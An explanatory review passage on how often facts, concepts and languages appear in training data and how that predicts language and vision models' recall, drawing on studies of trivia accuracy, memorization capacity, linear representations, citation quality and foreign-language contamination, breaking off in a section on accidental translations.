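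10 × log₁₀(1/0.7) ≈ 1.5 points

The deletions also reduced each question's document count to zero, as far as the linking program could detect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model learned these facts from those documents. It does not test whether going from 100 documents to 1,000 would add 10 points, because the team never trained a model after deleting only some of a question's documents.

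### The quadrillion-parameter forecast

Increasing model size also improves accuracy slowly on rare questions, those with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on these questions against the logarithm of model size, and a straight line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). They extended the line to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people or a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction gives one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) as an example of the size needed, while their detailed analysis puts it above one quintillion (10¹⁸).

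Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B. The largest model tested was only about 300 times the size of the smallest, so a good fit within that range is weak evidence of what happens so far beyond it. The forecast also assumed that future models would resemble larger versions of BLOOM, trained the same way and answering without reasoning.

Models have since become much better at answering difficult factual questions from memory. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models by accuracy on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. As of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads that ranking with 79%.

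Neither test selects its questions by counting documents. The questions were originally ones that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, a description of the test by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs it independently. Scores also depend on how readily a model guesses. When Epoch AI asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that there was no penalty for guessing, and the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it retested.

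Li's test, which has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, comes closer to measuring knowledge of rare facts. GPT-5.5 answered 67% correctly in the second most obscure tier, and the best models reached 22% to 28% in the most obscure one, partly through lucky guesses. From GPT-5.5's overall score, Li estimates that it holds as much factual knowledge as an open model with 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters, a small fraction of a quadrillion.

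Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points, and newer models scored barely higher than older ones of the same size. However, the way the questions were selected makes this pattern look more regular than it is. Li sorted the questions into tiers by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped the roughly 15% that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

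The forecast now looks much too pessimistic about what models need to answer difficult factual questions. Outsiders can't check it directly, because they would need the training corpora of the strongest models to count the relevant documents. The gap in accuracy between popular and rare subjects remains. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports that GPT-5's long answers about named entities had factuality scores of 0.74 to 0.88 for popular entities and 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones.

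GPT-5.4 omits facts more often than it gets them wrong. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities by how many statements Wikidata, a public database of facts, holds about them. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the expected information that it supplied, rose from 24% for the least documented group to 39% for the best documented. Its precision, the share of what it supplied that was correct, rose only from 76% to 79%.

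### Stored but hard to recall

A model can answer a question wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the fact. The model had to complete the passage or answer a question about the missing part, without reasoning first. The researchers counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers on either task were correct. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first show and which band first played at the Boardwalk club. The model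 had to pass all four.

The table below shows Gemini 3 Pro's results, with popularity measured by visits to the Wikipedia page. The last two columns cover only facts the model had stored.

| Source of the facts | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited 20% of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Least visited 20% of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

The gap between popular and rare facts was 5 points in storage and 21 in direct recall. Reasoning reduced the recall gap to 12.5 points. With reasoning, models trained for it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

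Given these results, accuracy in a large model may rise with mentions mostly because additional mentions make a stored fact easier to recall, for example by exposing the model to more than one wording or direction. Small models often fail to store the fact at all. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Kandpal and colleagues may well have been right that the models they tested failed to learn rare facts.

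The "rare" facts here are still fairly prominent, since they come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data. The near-complete storage that the team found may not extend to facts that appear only on a few obscure web pages. A model might also sometimes use clues in a 100-word passage to infer a fact it had not stored, though the team excluded easily guessed facts to limit this problem.

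### Looking up the answer

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt, so that the model can read the answer. Kandpal and colleagues first tested the ideal case by giving GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the correct answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare questions. The models now did better on rare questions than on common ones, as the human readers had.

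In practice, a search program has to find the passage. The team used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gave the models the top three. This improved accuracy at every level of frequency, most of all on questions with few relevant documents. BM25 was still slightly better at finding passages for questions with many relevant documents, so a mild dependence on frequency remained.

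That dependence can be stronger with other search methods. Dense retrievers learn from examples to turn questions and passages into lists of numbers, then look for similar lists. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes earlier work in which such retrievers did much worse than BM25 on simple questions about entities and coped mainly with common entities from their own training data. It argues that retrieval alone cannot close the gap for entities the retriever tends to miss.

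When the search succeeds, it still helps mostly with rare subjects. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models on matching names in several languages to the right entity. Retrieval added 3.8 points to its best system's score on the full test and 18.8 on a set of rare entities. On common entities, irrelevant search results could make a model miss an answer it would otherwise have gotten right, although models that reasoned first avoided this.

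Google's FACTS tests give an idea of how much search evens out differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these scores from late 2025:

| Model | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the difference within a row does not measure the gain from search. But the models are 46 points apart when they answer from memory and 11 points apart when they can search. If a model can search the web, the number of mentions in its training text may matter less than whether a readable page exists.

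### One fact in twelve languages

A corpus can mention a fact often in English and hardly ever in Greek. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each language, they counted the documents in the model's mostly English training corpus that contained both the subject and the answer as written in that language.

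After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation across all the languages between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation was weak after 20 billion tokens and strong after 125 billion. In English, the model reached about 80% accuracy after about 209 billion tokens and barely improved after that.

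The correlation describes the share of correct answers among facts of similar frequency. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers. For each language, they chose the frequency threshold that worked best and predicted that the model would recall every fact at or above it and no others. The last column of this selection from their results shows how many facts below the threshold the model still recalled.

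| Language | Threshold (documents) | Correct predictions | Rare facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Greek | 483 | 84% | 190 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The team considers these predictions good for most languages, but some are less impressive than they look. The model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success on every question would have been right about 80% of the time. In Arabic, the 209 rare facts that the model recalled account for nearly all the wrong predictions. The threshold there is so high that the rule may be doing well by predicting failure on almost everything.

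The thresholds are also hard to compare across languages. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so the French count for this fact includes English documents. This problem affects counts less in languages with their own script, such as Greek.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the rare facts that the model recalled to cross-lingual transfer, in which the model learns a fact in English and can use it in another language. Many of these facts concerned continents and religions, which have few possible answers, so guessing could explain some of the successes. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, where names often look similar to their English forms, the model recalled more kinds of fact, including citizenship.

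The model's internal activity supports the transfer explanation. When the model recalled a rare fact, its representation of the question was closer to that of the English version than when it got a rare fact wrong. This difference became clear after about 50,000 training steps. The evidence is still correlational, and the team notes that only a controlled change to the corpus could establish the cause. In practice, counting a fact's mentions in one language can underestimate what the model knows in that language.

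### Counting objects in captions and images

Images add another difficulty, because a caption may not mention what the picture shows. Udandarao and colleagues looked for their 4,029 concepts in both captions and images. For captions, they reduced words to their dictionary forms and indexed which captions contained each word. A concept of several words counted as present if all its words were. For images, they used RAM++, a model that tags a picture with every item it recognizes from a list. They then counted only the image-caption pairs in which both methods found the concept.

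Requiring a concept to appear in both the image and the caption made a difference, because some images and captions had no concept in common. This was true of 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M, which has about 400 million, and 36% in YFCC-15M, a smaller collection of photographs from Flickr.

The team tested 10 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to turn matching images and texts into similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and chooses the closest. The log-linear relation held across four training datasets, and also when CLIP had to find the right image for a caption.

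The trend also appeared in 24 models that generate images. The main measure was an automatic rating of how attractive the images were, which is only loosely related to whether they show the right object. Ratings by people and scores for how well the images matched the prompt showed similar trends.

Models might do better on common concepts only because a larger collection of goldfish pictures, for example, is more likely to include near copies of the goldfish in the test. To check this, the team removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million and tested models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell considerably, but the log-linear relation remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions, whose creators had chosen a very different mix of concepts from the web's.

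These controls make it unlikely that the link between accuracy and number of mentions is a coincidence of web data, but concepts can still differ in difficulty. A rare bird, for example, may be hard to tell from its relatives however many pictures a model was trained on.

The same problem affects *Let It Wag!*, which the team built from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) gives their average count in LAION-400M as about 1,096, or roughly one pair in 365,000. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on this test than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. The gap was smaller for the larger models that did well on ImageNet.

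### Familiar objects in new combinations

Collecting enough pictures of every object would be difficult, and collecting enough of every pair would be hopeless, because 4,000 objects form about 8 million possible pairs. It therefore matters whether counts of single objects can predict performance on new combinations, and two studies from 2025 reach different conclusions.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, looked for ordinary photographs whose particular set of objects never occurred together in CLIP's training data, although each object did. They summarized the frequencies *f* of the *n* objects in a photograph with the geometric mean:

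f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object occurs a million times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000. The ordinary average would be about 500,000 and would hide how rare the second object is.

The task was to match captions with photographs, and CLIP succeeded if the right match was among its top ten results. It did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for photographs, and slightly worse on the new ones when searching for captions. In both cases, the success rate rose steadily with the geometric mean. The team concludes that CLIP learns to recognize objects separately and can handle them in new combinations.

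The test is lenient in two ways. A photograph with five objects counts as new if the five never occurred together, even if every pair of them did. CLIP may also find the right photograph by recognizing just one or two distinctive objects.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how unusual each pair was. They used pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

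PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose two words each appear in 1% of captions. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01% of captions. If they appear together in 0.1%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 10, and the PMI is positive. A negative PMI means the words appear together less often than expected by chance. Because the formula divides by the frequency of each word, a pair of common objects can have a low PMI.

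The researchers generated about 200,000 images, each showing an object from ImageNet alongside something else, and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. The gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest model to 13.4 in the largest.

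An image generator might draw strange combinations badly, which would make them harder to recognize. Qu and Xie therefore took real ImageNet photographs and pasted a small picture of another object into each. The correlation fell to 0.75, but a gap of 10 points remained. Additional training on such edited photographs reduced this gap to 1 point but made almost no difference on the generated images, so the model had apparently adapted to pasted pictures without becoming better at unusual combinations in general.

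The two results can both be right. Wiedemer and colleagues used photographs of real scenes, so the objects plausibly belong together, and several of them could help CLIP find the match. Qu and Xie included pairs of objects that rarely appear together and required the name of one particular object, so the second object could only make the task harder. CLIP's general accuracy on an object seems to depend on how often it has seen that object, and accuracy drops when the object appears beside something unusual.

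Counting mentions of each item separately predicts accuracy even less well for facts than for pictured objects. A broom is still visible next to an unexpected object, but text that mentions only Dante or only Florence doesn't show that he was born there. A forecast for pictured objects can therefore start from the count for each object and correct for unusual pairings, while a forecast for facts needs the number of times the two items appear together.

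## How many repetitions and how large a model it takes to store a fact

Counting the documents that mention both Dante and Florence helps predict whether a model knows where Dante was born, but it does not show how many mentions are enough. To find out, several research groups have trained models on facts they invented or took from a database, repeating each fact a known number of times.

### Knowledge in bits per parameter

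Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography gives a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. A program chose every attribute at random except the place of work, which follows from the employer, so a model can reliably name a person's university only if it has stored that fact.

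This makes it possible to calculate how much there is to know. Picking one of *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits of information. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, so each person accounts for

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

A model may know some of this only partly. The researchers therefore add up its loss on the words that state the attributes, ignore the filler around them, and subtract:

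bits stored about a person = 47.6 − loss on that person's attributes, in bits

A model that has stored nothing gives every option equal probability and has a loss of 47.6 bits, which falls to zero once the model has stored everything and gives each correct answer a probability of 1. Storing which names exist takes about 7 more bits per person if there are a million people.

The team trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter, whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide. A million biographies contain about 55 million bits, so a model with about 30 million parameters can hold nearly all of them. After only 100 exposures, the best models stored about half as much, or 1 bit per parameter.

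At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. But each fact would have to appear about 1,000 times during training, and most statements in an encyclopedia probably appear far fewer times than that, even on the whole web.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give a higher estimate of capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so their figure measures everything a model can memorize. The earlier figure measures something different, because a model trained on biographies also has to learn how the sentences work. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds only about 3.6 gigabytes.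 Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed nearly that far, so the model can't keep most of the details.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but its capacity to store facts depends more on the total number. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, and its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model. Among the 41 open mixture-of-experts models in Li's test of obscure facts, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active size for 41%.

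### Why one exposure is rarely enough

One exposure to a fact changes a model's parameters only slightly, and training on later text can undo the change before the next exposure. This happened when Huang and colleagues left long gaps between examples.

In an early experiment, a model's accuracy on facts rose steeply with the number of times each fact appeared in its training data. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained a tiny version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on 800,000 random facts that each occurred between 1 and 100 times. They deliberately made the model too small to store all of them. Its accuracy was near zero for facts that occurred fewer than 15 times and about 80% for those that occurred 100 times.

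Facts that follow a pattern need far less repetition. In a second experiment, many facts applied to most members of a group, such as birds being able to fly. The model learned these perfectly although each occurred only once, and it got about 80% of the exceptions right. When the corpus contained ten copies of each exception, accuracy on the exceptions rose to 100%, but accuracy on the regular facts fell to about 90%. The model had limited capacity, and the extra copies shifted some of it from the regular facts to the exceptions.

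Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts from a table of 10 million companies, such as a company's founding date or legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts of which it could memorize at least 95%. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. It also grew with the number of passes through the facts, *E*, but with diminishing returns:

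C = C* − α × e^(−βE)

C is the capacity after E passes, C* is the most the model can hold, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than 35 passes, the models memorized almost nothing by this standard.

From similar runs on Wikidata, the team estimated that memorizing all of its roughly 15 billion facts would take a model with a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact, and 100 passes over the data. Models with more than a trillion parameters now exist, so the 100 passes are the harder condition to meet.

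The trivia results suggest lower thresholds, since the largest BLOOM model correctly answered a quarter of the questions that had only about ten relevant documents. But that model was hundreds of times larger than any that Lu and colleagues trained, and some trivia answers are easy to guess. The 95% rule is also strict, because a model that has memorized half of a set of facts does not meet it. The number of exposures a fact needs depends on the size of the model, how predictable the fact is and how much else the model is learning.

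Lu and colleagues also showed that later training can completely erase facts. A model trained only on book authors memorized 76% of them. When the same kind of model was then trained on the longitudes of companies, it remembered none of the book authors. This is an extreme case because the books never came up again, but a fact that appears only early in pretraining could be forgotten in a similar way.

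### Why larger models keep rare material

A larger model has more capacity and also forgets less between exposures. Huang and colleagues explain the reduced forgetting through the gradient, the direction in which the training algorithm moves the parameters after each batch of text. Once a model predicts common text well, that text produces only weak updates. A large model can reach this point and still have parameters left for rare tasks. A small model never reaches it, so common text keeps changing the parameters that a rare task needs.

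The team checked this in the OLMo models they had trained on ordinary text mixed with an invented comparison task. They measured how closely updates from the ordinary text aligned with the direction that matters for the task, where 0 means the two are unrelated. In the 20-million-parameter model, the average was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text often moved the relevant parameters by accident. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero.

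Longer training does not always make up for a model's small size. In the team's simplified networks, training ten times as long on the same mix of tasks did not reduce the loss further. Making the rare task more common can help, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may be more efficient than building a larger model. It is uncertain how well the explanation carries over from artificial tasks in small models to learning a fact such as a person's birthplace in a much larger one.

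### What varied wording changes

A fact that a model reads 1,000 times has had 1,000 exposures, whether the wording stays the same or changes. In Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments, a program rebuilt each biography every time from 50 sentence patterns per attribute and put the sentences in random order, so the model almost never saw the same text twice. In another version, each person had one fixed biography, which the model read 1,000 times.

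The model stored only slightly fewer bits with the fixed text, but it could hardly use them. It could complete the familiar sentence with the right birth date, but after further training on questions and answers about some of the people, it could answer almost no questions about the others. With varied wording, models could use nearly everything they had memorized, except when they were close to their storage capacity. Repeating the same page therefore helps much less than one would expect from the number of exposures, at least for answering questions.

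A language model can supply the variety. The team also had LLaMA 2 write 40 biographies of each person and trained a model on each biography 25 times. Capacity was again close to 2 bits per parameter, although LLaMA 2 had added irrelevant details that took up some room in the model.

The direction in which a fact is stated also matters. Lu and colleagues trained models to name a company's legal representative and also to name the company when given the representative. Learning the same facts in both directions took as much model capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. A single count of how often a corpus mentions a fact can therefore be misleading, because 1,000 mentions may include 990 in one direction and only ten in the other.

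### When a relation becomes linear

Frequency also affects the form in which a model represents what it knows. To complete the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to turn its internal representation of Miles Davis, a long list of numbers, into one that produces "trumpet". This normally takes many layers of complicated calculation. For some relations, though, one simple formula gives nearly the same result:

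o ≈ W × s + b

Here s is the model's representation of the musician in a middle layer, and o is the final representation, from which the model produces the instrument's name. W is a table of numbers that multiplies s, and b is a list of numbers added to the result. If the same W and b work for Miles Davis, Cat Stevens and most other musicians, the model has a linear representation of the relation.

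Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for such formulas in two OLMo models and GPT-J. They covered about two dozen relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. For each relation, they estimated W and b from eight examples, then used the formula to edit the model's activity and try to change its answers, for instance to "guitar" for Miles Davis's instrument. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of these edits worked.

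Whether a relation passed depended strongly on how often its pairs occurred together in the training text. Above the following average numbers of co-occurrences, relations were consistently linear:

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The success rate of the edits correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together (0.82) than with mentions of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59).

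In the OLMo models, the threshold was about the same after 41 billion tokens as after 2 trillion. A relation that reached 1,000 co-occurrences within 41 billion tokens made up about 50 times as large a share of the text as one that took 2 trillion, yet both became linear. This is some evidence that absolute counts can matter more than shares.

The threshold is an average over a relation, so it does not show whether the model knows any particular pair. A model can also recall facts without a linear representation. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the edits worked in 44% of cases, but OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples in the prompt. With only three models, it is hard to tell how the threshold depends on size. The threshold is similar to the 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments, but this is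 probably a coincidence, since many documents that mention both items do not state the fact.

### What the rest of the corpus contains

The other text in a corpus can matter as much as the number of exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other imaginary people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. With the same 100 exposures, the model stored about a twentieth as much from the original biographies as it had without the added text. Even after 1,000 exposures, it stored less than it had after 100 without the added text.

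The kind of surrounding text made a large difference. When the other seven-eighths of the text repeated the biographies of 1,000 people, the model stored the useful facts equally well. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A web address at the top of a page might have the same effect, by showing the model which pages contain facts worth storing.

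*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that when biographies were mixed into real web text, the number of training steps needed to learn them grew exponentially or faster as their share of the text shrank. If only the number of exposures mattered, halving the share would only have doubled the steps needed. When the share was small, longer training barely helped. The models tested had up to 6.9 billion parameters.

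This appears to contradict the stable thresholds in OLMo, but the explanation from Huang and colleagues could reconcile the two. When a model has spare capacity, each exposure adds to the last, so the number of exposures determines whether it learns a fact. A model without spare capacity may never store a fact that makes up only a small share of the corpus, because the fact competes with everything else there. Nobody has tested this directly by varying counts, shares and model sizes in a single experiment.

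### A formula for model size and topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million papers, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service, SourceVerify, searched publication catalogues for each reference and scored how well its title, authors, year, journal and identifier matched the records it found. Another language model scored the reference's relevance. They multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

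The team fitted the formula to 16 models with known sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, leaving out mixture-of-experts models:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters, which has to be in billions for the formula to match the scores, and S is the number of papers on the topic. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its value rises slowly near 0, fastest around 0.5 and slowly again near 1.

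For a model with 8 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, the expression in brackets is

1.48 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 6.08 − 5.19 ≈ −1.06

and σ(−1.06) is about 0.26. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Parameters | Quality with 1,200,000 papers | Quality with 32 papers | Papers needed for a quality of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | about 240 million |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | about 220,000 |
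| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | about 780 |

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds 1.48 to the expression in brackets. The number of papers would have to be multiplied by 10^(1.48/0.46), or about 1,600, to add as much. Going from the rarest topic to the most common one adds about as much as making the model 26 times as large.

Repeating a fact may help more than the formula suggests. S counts papers on a topic, and a new paper mostly adds new facts instead of repeating old ones. The models could also choose which ten papers to list, and the best-known papers on a topic with a million publications are not necessarily ten times as famous as those on a topic with 100,000. S is also a rough stand-in for how often the topic occurs in the training text, which the team could not see, so the formula may understate the effect of frequency. It may also overstate the effect of model size, since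 larger models often have more or better training data.

A second result supports the idea that larger models also store rarer facts. The correct references from Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations with 8 billion parameters and 806 with 405 billion. The smallest models recalled hardly any papers. Eight of the nine political science references from a model with 1 billion parameters were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication.

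The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation among the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of papers adds 18 percentage points. Models of the same size differed in quality by as much as 0.23, which neither input can explain. The study is observational, covers only English and uses a single prompt. One author co-founded SourceVerify, and the other four tested its accuracy. In their check, SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers 94% of the time and never accepted an invented reference as real.

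Predictions beyond the fitted range are less reliable. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The formula predicts 0.91 and 0.56, so it is accurate for the common topic but overestimates the score on the rare one. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are around a hundred times the size of the largest model in the fit, and extrapolating that far is a bigger problem than the difference between them.

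### How sharp thresholds produce a smooth curve

Experiments with invented facts often find something close to a threshold number of repetitions, below which a model recalls almost nothing. Tests on real questions show accuracy rising steadily with each tenfold increase in mentions, as Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia. Both results can be true because different facts have different thresholds, so overall accuracy rises gradually as more facts pass theirs.

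Suppose a model either knows a fact completely or not at all. Some facts need 10 mentions because they fit a pattern, while others need 100,000. If the numbers needed are spread evenly between these extremes on a logarithmic scale, the model knows none of the facts that have 10 mentions, 25% of those with 100, 50% of those with 1,000, 75% of those with 10,000 and all of those with 100,000. Average accuracy rises by 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in mentions, even though the model has not partly learned any fact.

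If most thresholds instead lie close to 1,000, the average stays low, climbs steeply around 1,000 and then levels off, giving an S-shaped curve like the one in the formula for scholarly references. Smith and colleagues explain their curve similarly. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere. The model recalls a concept only if frequent training has made that concept's signal stronger than the interference, which is weaker in larger models. The explanation fits the data, but they do not claim that it yields this exact formula.

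Li's results show the same kind of averaging across model sizes. Within each of the seven tiers of obscurity, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, and the curves for more obscure tiers begin to rise at larger sizes. From the best-known facts to the most obscure, straight-line fits to each tier give gains of about 7, 14, 28, 30, 22, 8 and 2 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. Small models already answer most questions in the first tier correctly, and even large models answer few in the last. The seven gains average to the 16 points per tenfold increase for the whole test, though sorting the questions by model size helped space the curves evenly.

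In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assumed that knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, that a model learns the most frequently used pieces first, and that the frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do. Under these assumptions, average loss also falls along a smooth power law, even though the model learns each piece all at once. They found tentative evidence that the pieces real language models use roughly follow the assumed frequencies.

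The slope of such a curve therefore depends on both the model and the mix of facts in the test. A model that gains 10 points per tenfold increase in mentions on one set of trivia questions may gain 5 on a set whose facts are harder to store, or 25 on a set whose facts are more alike in difficulty.

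## Languages present only in traces

Models trained on supposedly English text turned out to have some ability in dozens of other languages. One might expect a model to need a great deal of text in a language before it could do anything with it, since a language has thousands of words and many rules.

### Foreign text in English corpora

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, measured the non-English text in six collections used to train well-known English models. They ran a language classifier on each line and counted the line as non-English if the classifier's confidence passed a threshold. For C4, the largest collection, they classified about 14% of the documents and scaled up the result. Their estimates ranged from about 300,000 non-English tokens in a collection of books to 406 million in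 C4, even though C4's creators had already filtered it to keep only English.

RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, was trained on about 28.5 billion tokens from the other five collections. Of these, 222 million (0.78%) were not in English. Language classifiers make enough mistakes to miss a share this small.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the lines flagged as non-English in each collection. In a collection of stories, more than a quarter of these lines were actually English, often snippets of dialogue. But in the news collection that supplied 201 million of RoBERTa's 222 million non-English tokens, only six were, so the total is probably not a large overestimate. RoBERTa's mix of languages was haphazard, with slightly more Albanian than Spanish and only about 45,000 tokens of Chinese.

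RoBERTa's knowledge was tested by freezing the model and training a simple program to label each word as a noun, verb and so on from the model's internal activity. The table compares the smaller version of RoBERTa with a baseline that gives each word its most common label, and with XLM-R, a model deliberately trained on many languages.

| Language | Tokens in RoBERTa's training text | Baseline | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
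|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 40.3 million | 90.7% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Dutch | 4.8 million | 81.9% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
| Finnish | 1.9 million | 74.4% | 77.3% | 95.8% |
| Estonian | 828,000 | 78.5% | 74.5% | 90.7% |
| Catalan | 293,000 | 91.0% | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| Greek | 170,000 | 81.1% | 66.6% | 95.4% |
| Basque | 7,000 | 77.6% | 72.7% | 88.7% |

RoBERTa nearly matched XLM-R in Spanish but fell below the baseline in Estonian, Greek and Basque. It did well in Catalan for the amount of Catalan text, probably because Catalan resembles Spanish. Across all the languages tested, the rank correlation between the amount of text in a language and accuracy was 0.59 for this version of RoBERTa and 0.67 for a larger one. Grammatical similarity to English correlated less strongly with accuracy.

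The amount of text predicted accuracy much less well for two other English models, BERT and T5. Both replaced many unfamiliar characters with a symbol meaning "unknown", and T5 did this to about 40% of Greek tokens. A model learns little from text in this form, however much of it the corpus contains.

### Accidental translations

Translation is much harder than labelling words. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) investigated how PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, had learned to translate without deliberately being trained on translations. They suspected that its corpus of 780 billion tokens contained some by accident.

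To find translated pairs, the team used a program that identifies the language of each token, and kept passages containing stretches of both English and another language. They split these passages into sentences and converted each sentence into a list of numbers, using a model that produces similar lists for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. They counted two sentences in the same passage as a translated pair if their lists were similar enough.

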